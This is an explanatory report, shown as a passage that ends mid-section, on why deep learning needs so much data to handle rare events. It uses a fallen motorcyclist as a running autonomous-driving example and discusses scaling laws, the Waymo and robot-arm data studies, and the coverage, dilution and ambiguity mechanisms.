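# Data inefficiency in deep learning and deep reinforcement learning, and the problem of rare events

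## Rare events, training data and the argument in outline

Deep learning, which fits large neural networks to data, underlies most current systems for recognising images, producing text and controlling robots. It usually needs far more data than a person to reach comparable skill. People typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours (Liu and Feng, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, 2024), while self-driving cars have covered millions of test miles and still struggle with rare, dangerous situations. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) calls such situations "the central open challenge in autonomous driving". Any robot that can hurt someone faces the same difficulty.

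The example used throughout is a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. It comes from an essay by the driving-technology company Mobileye, *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), which gives the event's probability only as p, a number much smaller than one. Here p is one in a million driving clips, an illustrative figure, not a measured one. If each clip lasts 20 seconds, as in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, a million clips amount to about 5,600 hours of driving.

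### How a network learns from data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, the network turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the label "pedestrian". A loss function compares that output with the correct answer and returns a number that is larger when the output is worse. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over all the training examples.

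The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which Hardt and Recht (2021), in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, trace to work by Robbins and Monro in 1951. At each step the computer picks a training example at random and works out the gradient of the loss on it, meaning the direction in which a change of parameters would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

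new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss on that example

In practice, engineers average the gradient over a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch, because the gradient from a single example is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset. Hardt and Recht apply SGD to the simple task of finding the number with the smallest total squared distance to a list of numbers. With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, SGD arrives at the mean of the list. Every entry has equal weight in the mean, so an entry that appears once in a million moves the result by about a millionth of its distance from the mean of the rest. A neural network is far more complicated, but its training objective also weights examples equally.

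A robot needs a policy, the learned rule that maps what it senses to what it does. Imitation learning trains the policy to copy the recorded actions of people or other experts. In its basic form this is supervised learning, with the expert's action as the correct answer at each moment. But the recordings contain only the situations the experts got into. A careful driver rarely drifts towards the kerb, so a policy trained to copy careful drivers has few examples of how to recover from a drift.

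In reinforcement learning (RL), a policy learns from numerical rewards instead of correct answers. After the policy acts and its surroundings respond, a formula chosen by the designer calculates the reward, for instance a small positive number for progress and a large negative one for a collision. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected total reward. The policy can therefore learn the consequences of a mistake, but only by making the mistake, on a real road or in a simulator.

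Sample efficiency is how well a system performs for a given number of examples or trials. If two networks train on the same 10,000 clips, the one that makes fewer errors afterwards is more sample-efficient. It is harder to compare machines with people fairly, because a learner driver's hundred hours of practice don't include the years in which that person learned what motorcycles are and how people look when they are hurt.

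### Rare events, long tails, edge cases and out-of-distribution inputs

Writers on robot safety often use these four terms as if they meant the same thing. ARCADE (2021), a European project on automated driving, ended a workshop on edge cases by calling for more work on terminology, because two of the bodies that write specifications for the field used different definitions.

A rare event is a situation with a very small probability per mile, hour or example. Rarity here refers to how often the situation occurs in the world, regardless of how often it appears in the training data.

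A long tail is a large collection of rare situations whose combined probability is not negligible. Xu and colleagues searched about 6.4 million miles of driving logs for challenging scenes, such as debris in the road or a vehicle cutting in. Automatic filters selected 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about three tenths of those, or 0.03% of the total. If every kind of scene in that 0.03% were as rare as the fallen motorcyclist, there would be about 300 kinds.

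Whether engineers can fix dangerous surprises one by one depends heavily on how many kinds there are. In the talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018), a Carnegie Mellon engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, compared two cases with the same overall rate of one dangerous surprise per million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each appearing once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing turns up each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each appearing once per 100 billion miles. The same billion miles turns up 1% of them, and even after engineers fix all of those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

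Liu and Feng object that the difficulty comes from the rarity of dangerous situations in a world with very many variables, not from the shape of the tail. They are right about learning any single danger, because only that danger's own probability p matters. But Koopman calculates how much danger remains after the repairs, and the shape of the tail determines that amount.

Some researchers use "long tail" more loosely. Wagner and colleagues ranked the scene types in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, by frequency. They defined the long tail as all types outside the most common ones that together make up 80% of scenes. About 88% of nuScenes scenes are in daylight, so night driving falls in the long tail, though it isn't rare on real roads.

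In the rest of this report, an edge case is a situation that the training data lack or under-represent, whether or not it is rare in the world. This definition follows *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (Koopman, 2026), which gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may lack this combination, particularly if the cars that gathered the data avoided roadworks.

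Other definitions classify events differently. *Edge case* (2022), from the British standards body BSI, reserves the term for a single value that is "rare but plausible" and calls a combination of such values a corner case. Tech Brew (2026), a trade publication, reported that the trouble Waymo's cars had around school buses does not count as an edge case because school buses are relatively common. On Koopman's definition, it counts if the training data contained too few examples of them. But he also holds that any mistake without an equipment fault shows that the car met an edge case, which makes it true by definition that edge cases cause these mistakes. The claim can be tested only if someone counts the training examples separately from the failures.

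An out-of-distribution input comes from conditions that differ from those in which the training data were collected. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed precise definition of the term. They give the example of a delivery drone that has to fly at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. In a subtler example from Koopman, engineers collect data on dry and rainy days, and the car then meets a road that is still damp after the rain has stopped. The network may treat the road as fully dry or fully wet because it has no examples of the state in between. This input is out-of-distribution but not rare, since damp roads are common.

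Sinha and colleagues note that a model can also fail on rare inputs when training and use draw on exactly the same distribution, because a finite dataset held too few of them. If the training clips are a random sample of the roads on which the car will drive, the fallen motorcyclist is a rare event and an edge case, but not out-of-distribution. Collecting data in new weather or new cities would not solve this problem.

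### Average loss and safety in each scenario

For the running example, the quantity that training reduces splits into two parts:

average loss = (1 − p) × average loss on all other clips + p × average loss on fallen-motorcyclist clips

Suppose the loss is 0.01 on other clips and 1, a complete failure, whenever a motorcyclist is lying in the road. Eliminating that failure would lower the average loss by one part in ten thousand. Reducing the loss on all other clips by 1% would lower the average a hundred times as much. A car with no other fault would average about 5,600 hours between failures, which might look respectable in a report, even though the car would fail every time it met a fallen motorcyclist.

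Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore add a second measure alongside the average. They group clips into scenarios that a person could name, and average the loss in each scenario over many variations, such as different clothing, lighting and positions of the rider. They measure safety by the loss in the worst scenario. This measure does not depend on the probability p, so a reproducible failure counts in full however rare the scenario is, while a single odd frame or wrong label counts for little.

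Taken literally, this criterion gives a danger that arises once a century the same weight as one that arises daily, and no engineering budget could meet it. Expected harm, which multiplies probability by severity and by the amount of driving, is a more defensible standard, but the car in the example still fails it. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would encounter a fallen motorcyclist nearly twice a day. The ordinary training loss is the wrong guide by either standard, unless it accounts for the severity of the harm.

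### The argument in steps

The argument for concern is that a neural network needs many examples of a situation to handle it well, and rare situations provide few. People's safety depends on how some of these situations are handled, so a system that performs well on average can still be dangerous in particular rare cases.

The number of examples a network needs has to be determined empirically. Error generally falls as a small power of the amount of data. Scarce data also hurts performance outside driving. *Beyond the Majority* (2026) compared robot-arm policies trained on a full set of demonstrations with policies that had only a few demonstrations for some tasks. On those tasks, the policies with few demonstrations were about four times as likely to fail while approaching the target. Once the arm had reached the target, they were about 1.6 times as likely to fail in the rest of the task.

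Once someone has measured p, the fraction of clips that show a rare situation, a random collection of N clips can be expected to contain N × p examples on average. A million clips would contain one fallen motorcyclist on average, and about 37% of such collections would contain none. Koopman compares this to studying a lottery by buying a million tickets when the odds of the grand prize are one in 292 million. The sample will almost certainly miss the grand prize, which is the outcome that matters most. Liu and Feng add that examples become rarer as a system improves, because a safer car gets into fewer dangerous situations. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that rarity makes the gradient noisier.

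How much safety depends on rare situations is again a question of fact. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assert that rare situations together account for most of the risk, but they give no measurement, and their essay promotes a Mobileye tool for finding such cases. Some of the danger also lies in ordinary traffic, as the school buses illustrate.

The formula above is enough to establish the last step, that a system can perform well on average and still be dangerous in particular cases. Experiments show that this happens in practice. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually indicated the type of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average but 60.0% for the worst combination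 of bird and background. In a similar test on hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The networks had classified nearly all the training images correctly, including those from rare groups, so the failure was in generalising from a few images to new ones. The misleading backgrounds contributed to this failure, so scarcity alone does not explain the gap.

A system with a better average score can be worse at detecting a particular danger. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five models on chest X-rays. MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, 69.8%, but detected only 38% of the 432 collapsed lungs, while Lingshu, at 62.0% overall, detected 67%. Two other models detected none, though their overall scores were barely above chance. Kale and Bajwa did not trace the misses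 to scarce training data, so the cause remains open. For robot arms, *SafeManip* (2026) reported that on one of its two benchmarks, between 29% and 42% of each policy's runs broke at least one safety rule, including some runs that completed the task.

The most questionable step in the argument is the claim that a network needs many examples of the specific situation. A learner driver with 100 hours of practice has seen the equivalent of 18,000 clips and, at the assumed p, has less than a 2% chance of having encountered a fallen motorcyclist. Most learners would still brake for one, because they know what a person lying in the road is. If a network could use knowledge from outside its driving data as reliably, a shortage of fallen motorcyclists in that data would matter much less.

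## How much data supervised deep learning needs

To estimate how many examples a network needs, researchers train it on datasets of several sizes and measure its error on new examples each time. The results usually lie close to a curve of this form, a scaling law:

error = floor + constant × D^(−a)

Here D is the number of training examples. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data, for instance because chance partly decides the correct answer. The rest of the error is reducible, and the exponent a determines how fast it falls as D grows. The constant cancels in the ratio of the old reducible error to the new one, so cutting that error a hundredfold requires a dataset 100^(1/a) times as large.

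| Exponent a | Growth in data that halves the reducible error | Growth in data that cuts it a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 100 times |
| 0.28 | about 12 times | about 14 million times (10^7) |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 10^20 times |

Suppose the fleet of 1,000 cars from the earlier example starts with a million clips. Recording enough clips for a hundredfold cut would take eight weeks if a were 1, about 21,000 years if a were 0.28, and about ten million times the age of the universe if a were 0.1.

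*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) derives an exponent of 1 for a network of fixed size whose training set grows without limit. In practice, researchers enlarge the network along with the dataset, and the exponents they measure are usually much smaller.

### Which exponent the Chinchilla study found

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that collecting more data is a prohibitively expensive route to safe driving. Their argument relies on the last row of the table. They attribute an exponent below 0.1 to "the Chinchilla law", a result about language models, and calculate from it that reducing the error from 10^−2 to 10^−4 takes 10^20 times as much data. Their companion essay on the long tail extends the calculation to an error of 10^−6, which raises the factor to 10^40.

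The Chinchilla study reports a different exponent. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. The training texts ran from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their fitted formula has one term for the number of parameters, N, and one for the number of tokens, D:

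loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The data exponent is therefore 0.28. To test their conclusions, the team trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of its predecessor Gopher, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher using the same amount of computation.

Even an exponent of 0.28 is probably too low. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the formula, getting a data exponent of 0.37 (standard error 0.02) and a floor of 1.82. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. At 0.37, a hundredfold cut takes about 300,000 times as much data.

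Mobileye's figure does match an older study of language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models on 22 million to 23 billion tokens and found that loss fell as D^(−0.095), where D is the number of tokens in the dataset. In their formula, loss approaches zero as D grows, although they noted that it must flatten out before reaching zero.

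Leaving out the floor can account for most of the difference. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the term for N vanishes when the network is very large. As the dataset then grows from one billion to ten billion tokens, the reducible loss falls from 1.24 to 0.65, but the total loss falls only from 2.93 to 2.34. A formula without a floor would need an exponent of about 0.10 to match that fall in total loss. This is close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095, partly by luck, since the two teams used different text, but the same curve can yield either exponent depending on whether the formula includes a floor.

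The choice greatly changes the answer. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, cutting the whole loss a hundredfold takes about 10^21 times as much data. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, no amount of data would be enough, because the loss cannot fall below 1.69. Under that formula, a hundredfold cut in only the part of the loss that depends on data takes 14 million times as much. Both calculations also extrapolate far beyond their evidence, since Kaplan and colleagues' datasets span a factor of about 1,000 and Hoffmann and colleagues' a factor of 100. Mobileye's 10^20 is therefore not a credible forecast. A weaker form of Mobileye's practical conclusion still holds, because no carmaker can collect even 300,000 times as much driving data.

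There is also little reason to expect driving to have the same exponent as text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the data exponents of language models from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the model sees more of the preceding text. Their formula has no adjustable parameters, and it matched the curves they measured on two collections of text. Road traffic has its own statistics, including a long tail. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive a small exponent from that tail in a simplified model.

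### Why loss is not a failure rate

The language studies measure cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, averaged over all examples. A model with a lower loss can still fail more often, so a loss of 10^−4 does not mean one failure in ten thousand. For example, consider two driving models that always take the action they rate most probable. Model A gives the right action a probability of 60% every time, so its loss is 0.51 and it never makes a mistake. Model B gives the right action a probability of almost 100% in 999 cases out of 1,000, but only 0.005% in the remaining case. Its average loss is about 0.01, one fiftieth of model A's, yet it fails once in every thousand decisions.

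A model can drive perfectly and still have a loss above zero. For example, a driver may pass a parked van a little earlier or a little later, and no amount of data will let the model predict which. Both choices are safe, so this floor on the loss does not imply a minimum number of crashes.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) compared a real robot arm's performance with its prediction error, the average squared difference between its actions and a person's. A lower error often did not mean better performance, so the researchers had people score each trial instead.

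Even driving scores can fail to reveal weaknesses. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained imitation policies on growing numbers of nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset and tested them in a driving simulator. Collisions and departures from the road became less frequent with more data, but the improvement levelled off after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours of driving.

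The team then trained simple classifiers to read predictions about nearby vehicles from the networks' internal activity. In near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle often appeared too late to help. The policies also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles at random, which should have made driving easier. The policies had apparently learned to use surrounding traffic as a cue even where it was irrelevant, and their good average scores did not reflect this.

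### Waymo's scaling study

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study from Waymo itself, used much more driving data. Its recordings cover 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles, all with human safety drivers in control. The training set has 541 million overlapping examples drawn from 59.8 million half-minute segments sampled from these recordings. In each example, the network receives five seconds of history and predicts how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. The history lists the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights, and the position, speed and size of each road user, and doesn't include video.

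The team trained 84 networks, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on seven compute budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. A larger network can process fewer examples within a fixed budget, so the best size lies between the extremes. For each budget, the researchers plotted loss against network size, fitted a parabola and took its lowest point as the best size. They estimated the best number of examples in the same way.

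The best number of parameters grew as computation to the power 0.63, and the best number of examples grew as computation to the power 0.44. With ten times the computation, the best network therefore has about 4.3 times as many parameters and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. In a formula like that of Hoffmann and colleagues, these figures imply only that the exponent for data is about 1.4 times the exponent for network size. They don't determine the exponent a, which describes how error falls with data, because both exponents could be large or small.

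The loss fell roughly as a power of the computing budget, and the curve fitted much better once the team added a floor. Part of that floor may come from the real unpredictability of traffic. The team suspected that the limited size of the dataset, the overlap between examples and the simplified description of each scene also contributed.

For safety, the most relevant part of the study is its closed-loop test, in which the model's actions change what happens next. The researchers first briefly trained each network further to plan for the Waymo car alone and follow a given route. In the simulator, some of the other road users replayed recorded movements, while others reacted to the car. Every tenth of a second, the network generated 128 possible paths, and the program chose one for the car to follow that lay close to the others and made good progress. A 30-second run failed if the car collided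 or travelled significantly further or less far than the human driver had. Because a model might avoid collisions by hardly moving, the team adjusted all the models beforehand to be about equally assertive.

Failures fell as the training budget grew, following a curve similar to the one for loss. Several earlier studies had found that better prediction scores did not lead to better driving, but Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared models of different designs, whereas theirs changed only the scale.

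The result does not establish a scaling law for crashes, because a car that drives too slowly counts as a failure just as much as one that hits someone. Larger budgets went to both larger networks and more data, so data alone did not produce the improvement. The team warns that its budgets cover too narrow a range to establish that failures follow a power law. Waymo's announcement, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), is less careful, and says developers can begin to know "with certainty" that better and larger datasets and models will improve performance.

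The study also found that, for the same amount of training computation, the best language model is about 50 times larger than the best driving model. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so the smaller driving model is trained on far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues tentatively suggest that driving models need this extra data to learn less common ways of driving, because most recordings show routine behaviour such as going straight. They also suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge than language and more spatial reasoning, so a small network may be enough.

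If uncommon manoeuvres cause the gap, training on more of them should reduce the amount of data needed, but if stored knowledge causes it, we can learn little about rare events from it. The study tested neither explanation. Earlier research on other kinds of data found best model sizes that differed by a factor of 10 to 100, with language needing the largest models. The gap therefore does not by itself show that driving has unusually many rare cases.

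By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). That is about 36 times the distance in the scaling study. If all those miles were as useful for training as the study's, the extra data would cut the reducible error by 63% at an exponent of 0.28 and by 30% at 0.1.

### Robot arms: diversity or quantity

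A car records data whenever someone drives it, but a person usually has to demonstrate each task to a robot arm. Controlled studies of how such robots improve with data remain rare, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). The largest collections are in industry. The survey cites the company Generalist AI, which reports more than 270,000 hours of manipulation data.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* is one of the most careful of these studies. The team collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and tested the resulting policies in more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The tasks included pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat. The researchers varied the number of rooms, objects and demonstrations separately, and tested the robot only in rooms or with objects that were absent from the training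 data.

The variety of demonstrations mattered far more than their quantity. Performance rose roughly as a power law with the number of rooms and objects, whereas extra demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which reviews this evidence, puts the limit at about 50 demonstrations per combination of room and object. Performance levelled off at 400 demonstrations with 8 combinations and at 1,600 with 32. The same review summarises results from Black and colleagues (2025), whose robot generally did better in unfamiliar homes as they increased the number of locations from 3 to 104 while holding the number of samples constant.

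Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, reached a similar conclusion with a collection of more than a million demonstrations. They pretrained a policy on each of three equal-sized samples from the collection, then trained every policy further on the same demonstrations of four test tasks, such as folding shorts and making a sandwich. On a scale from 0 to 1, the policy whose sample covered only a tenth of the settings scored 0.33, and the policy pretrained on the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the tests scored 0.36. The policy whose sample covered every task and setting scored highest, at 0.46, even though fewer of its demonstrations involved the skills in the test.

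More data still helped once the data were varied. The score rose from 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations to 0.58 with a million. Shi and colleagues fitted a power law to the shortfall from a perfect score and got an exponent of 0.08, which would mean that halving the shortfall takes nearly 6,000 times as much data. But the fit uses only four points and has no floor, so it may understate the exponent, as the fit without a floor did for language.

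Not every kind of variety was useful. The people demonstrating the tasks moved at different speeds, so similar scenes came with movements of different lengths, which made the policy harder to learn. The team trained a second network to estimate the normal speed for each scene and adjusted the recordings to match. This raised the score from 0.46 to 0.53, as much as collecting 2.5 times the pretraining data. Variety in the type of robot was unnecessary, because a policy pretrained on one robot adapted to others about as well as one pretrained on many.

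Unlike the scores above, the results in *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) include outright failure rates, measured on a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm had to push a square peg into a hole. With a clearance of 10 millimetres, the failure rate fell with an exponent of 0.72 as demonstrations were added, so cutting it a hundredfold would take about 600 times as many demonstrations. With a clearance of 4 millimetres, the exponent was 0.19, and the same cut would take more than 10 billion times as many. The robot, the training method and the kind of data were the same in both cases. The researchers trained only one policy for each combination of clearance and dataset size, and hundredfold cuts are far beyond the range they measured. Still, the exponent declined steadily as the clearance shrank, which indicates that there is no single exponent even for one robot doing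 one job.

### Making limited data go further

The simplest way to save data is to train on the same examples repeatedly. *Mind to Hand* (2025) tested a formula for the value of such repetition on robot demonstrations. In the standard version of the formula, each further pass is worth less than the one before:

effective data = unique data × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

R is the number of repetitions, and R* is a constant that researchers estimate from training runs. If R* were 10, a dataset could never be worth more than 11 times its actual size, however often the network trained on it. The formula closely predicted the loss that *Mind to Hand* measured. But repetition does not replace variety. Policies trained without artificially varied copies of the recordings did poorly when real conditions changed.

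Larger networks can also learn more from each example. Kaplan and colleagues found that large language models reached the same loss as small ones with fewer tokens. For driving, Baniodeh and colleagues showed that networks can learn from the road users a car observes. They trained networks on the movements of road users around Waymo's cars, but not on the cars' own movements, and then tested how well the networks predicted the cars' paths. Ten miles of observing others was as useful as two to three miles of expert driving. All the recordings came from Waymo's own cars, so footage from elsewhere might be less useful.

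These savings are valuable but small beside the factors in the table at the start of this section. At an exponent of 0.28, a method that makes every example worth 2.5 examples reduces the reducible error by about 23%. To reach a hundredfold reduction, engineers would have to raise the exponent or change the task. Xu and colleagues did something similar. Their formula for the number of demonstrations includes a limit on precision, near which the number needed rises extremely fast. Adding a camera to the robot's wrist, or using a more effective expert to generate the demonstrations, moved the limit, which made finer work possible.

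In these studies, choosing what to record reduced the amount of data needed the most. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, four people with hand-held grippers spent one afternoon recording towel-folding and charger-unplugging in many different places. The resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new environments with unfamiliar objects. One failure in ten attempts may be tolerable for folding towels, but a robot that can hurt someone would need to fail far less often. Even one failure in a thousand attempts would require a hundredfold reduction in the failure rate.

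## Why rare cases are learned last

Scaling laws describe average error, but the error on a rare case can fall much later than the average. A network can't learn from a rare case until it appears in the training data, which takes a number of examples proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability of the case. Once it appears, the common examples around it dilute its effect on the parameters. If the common examples also have several right answers each, they add noise that can obscure that effect. Together, these two problems can make the required number of examples proportional to 1/p², but a better training method can avoid much of the increase.

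### Coverage

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner with a perfect memory and no ability to generalise. It works like a lookup table: it stores the right answer to every case in its training data and fails on every case it has not met. If p_i is the probability of case number i, the expected error after n examples is:

error = sum over all cases of p_i × (1 − p_i)^n

Each term is the chance that the next example shows case i, multiplied by the chance that none of the first n examples did.

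A carmaker can easily collect enough driving data to cover a single known danger. At the assumed p of one in a million, it needs 4.6 million clips, or about 26,000 hours of driving, for a 99% chance of recording at least one fallen motorcyclist. The fleet of 1,000 cars from the earlier example would record that much in three days. A carmaker can also cover a short list of dangers. If there are 300 kinds, each as rare as the fallen motorcyclist, five million clips leave about two of them unrecorded, and ten million probably leave none.

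A long tail is harder to cover. Hutter assumed a Zipf distribution, in which p_i is proportional to i^(−b) when the cases are ranked from most to least common. With b = 2, the tenth case is a hundredth as likely as the first. After n examples, the table contains nearly all the cases with a probability well above 1/n and very few of those well below it. The remaining error is therefore roughly the combined probability of all cases rarer than 1/n, which takes two steps to work out:

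1. The probability p_i drops to 1/n at a rank of about n^(1/b).
2. The cases beyond rank r have a combined probability proportional to r^(−(b−1)).

Putting the rank from step 1 into step 2 gives

error ∝ n^(−(b−1)/b)

With b = 2, the exponent is 0.5, so cutting the error a hundredfold takes 10,000 times as much data. With b = 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, and the same cut takes ten billion times as much. Even a learner that never forgets anything can therefore improve very slowly when the data has a long tail.

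The power law holds only while there are still rarer cases to find. Hutter tested the formula on the words of a book, more than half of which appeared only once. The error followed a power law fairly well at first and then fell faster, because a book contains a finite number of words. It is unknown whether the dangers on the road run out in a similar way.

Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, mainly because real networks generalise from one case to another. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts it with an artificial task in which hidden rules combine small parts into larger ones. On this task, the error of deep networks stays high until there is enough data to reveal the rules, then drops steeply. A network that has learned the rules does not need to have seen every combination.

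### Dilution

A fallen motorcyclist appears in about one in a thousand batches of 1,000 random clips. Even in that batch, the clip has only a thousandth of the weight in the average gradient.

Liu and Feng turned this observation into the theorem that the first section mentioned. They divide the training examples into a rare, critical set with total probability p and a common set. For any one parameter, let Y be the gradient on a randomly drawn example and μ its average over all examples. Liu and Feng compare two ways of estimating μ from n random examples. The ordinary estimate averages Y over all n of them. The selective estimate does the same but replaces Y with zero for every common example. They make two assumptions:

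- The common examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, because their individual contributions cancel out.
- The average of Y² is the same among the rare examples as among all examples.

Under the first assumption, both estimates are correct on average. They differ in variance, the average squared distance from μ. For a single example, the variances are:

ordinary estimate: average of Y² − μ²

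selective estimate: p × average of Y² − μ²

The factor p in the second line comes from the second assumption, that only a fraction p of the examples count. The selective variance is at most p times the ordinary one, because it subtracts all of μ², while p times the ordinary variance subtracts only pμ². Using n examples divides both variances by n and leaves their ratio unchanged. Including the common examples therefore multiplies the variance by at least 1/p, which is a million for the fallen motorcyclist.

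Liu and Feng write that the variance could increase "exponentially with the rarity" of the critical events. The growth is exponential only because they define rarity on a logarithmic scale, as r = −log10(p), so an event with a probability of one in a million has a rarity of 6. The factor in their theorem is 10^r, which equals 1/p, so it becomes ten times larger when an event becomes ten times rarer.

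With the ordinary estimate, the number of examples needed to keep the random error below μ grows as 1/p². The common examples cancel out, so μ equals p times the average gradient on the rare examples. When the event becomes ten times rarer, μ² becomes a hundred times smaller while the variance of the ordinary estimate hardly changes, so it takes a hundred times as many examples. With the selective estimate, the number grows only as 1/p, the same as for coverage. Liu and Feng also warn about this shrinking signal-to-noise ratio in a 2022 preprint of their paper.

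The two assumptions tend to hold at different stages of training. Liu and Feng argue that the second is most plausible at the beginning, when the parameters are random and the network responds to every example in an equally arbitrary way. But the gradients from ordinary clips do not cancel at that stage, because an untrained network makes consistent mistakes on them. Later they do cancel on average, but by then a network that fits each ordinary clip closely has small gradients on all of them, so they add little noise. The full factor of 1/p applies only if ordinary clips keep producing large gradients that cancel out.

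Liu and Feng reply that neither assumption has to hold exactly. They train simulated traffic to challenge a self-driving car, and ordinary driving contains almost no information about how to do that, so the first assumption is reasonable in their application. They add that choosing the critical set is difficult. For training a car to drive, the set should include near misses as well as crashes, because the gradient also has to reflect successful escapes.

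Dilution slows learning even when there is no random noise at all. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, give a simple example in which each class of example has its own parameter, and the training loss weights each class by its frequency p. After t steps of gradient descent on the whole dataset, the fraction of the initial error that remains for a class is:

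(1 − step size × p)^t

The most common class limits the step size, because steps that are too large for that class make training unstable. If that class makes up nearly all the data, the step size can be about 1. With that step size, a class that makes up one in a million examples still has 37% of its error left after a million steps.

Kunstner and colleagues reproduced the effect in a network that classifies images. Half of their data contained ordinary handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images of each. For the other half, they added barcodes to copies of the digits to create about 10,000 new classes with five images each. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, although every step used the entire dataset.

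Adam, which most developers of large language models use instead of plain SGD, helps with rare classes by dividing each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Parameters that matter only for rare classes therefore take relatively larger steps. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) quantifies the benefit for a simple model that predicts the next word from the current one. When word frequencies follow Zipf's law with b = 1, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. For a simplified version of Adam, it grows only as the square root, which means about 100 times fewer steps at common vocabulary sizes. When frequencies fall off faster, the simplified Adam loses this advantage and can do worse than gradient descent.

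*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) tested a newer optimizer, Muon, on questions about individuals whose frequency in the training text followed a power law. Muon learned the rarest individuals substantially faster than Adam, while SGD did poorly on them.

These experiments mostly measure how quickly a network fits its training data. A network can fit five images of a class and still misclassify a sixth, as the waterbirds example in the first section showed. But slow fitting is a fault of the training method, which engineers can change without collecting more driving data.

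A small network may never learn rare cases, however long it trains. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest product of frequency and strength. A larger network keeps the same features and adds rarer or weaker ones. This matters for self-driving cars because the best networks in Waymo's scaling study were far smaller than comparable language models.

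### Ambiguity

When a driver passes a parked van, the recording shows only one of the two safe choices described earlier. Each clip produces a large gradient towards the choice that driver made, even if the network already gives both choices the right probabilities. Over many clips, these gradients cancel out. Ambiguity is therefore one way both of Liu and Feng's assumptions can hold late in training.

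Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua built an artificial learning problem around this idea. A network with one hidden layer takes lists of d numbers as input. In 90% of examples, the input is a noisy version of one common situation that has two equally correct labels, and each example is labeled with one of the two at random. The other 10% are divided among many rare cases, whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. Each rare case has only one correct label, and to learn it, the network has to move its parameters far enough along one particular direction in the d-dimensional space.

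Over T steps of SGD, with one example per step, two forces act along that direction:

- Signal: the rare case appears about p × T times, and each time it pushes the parameters the right way. The total push is proportional to pT.
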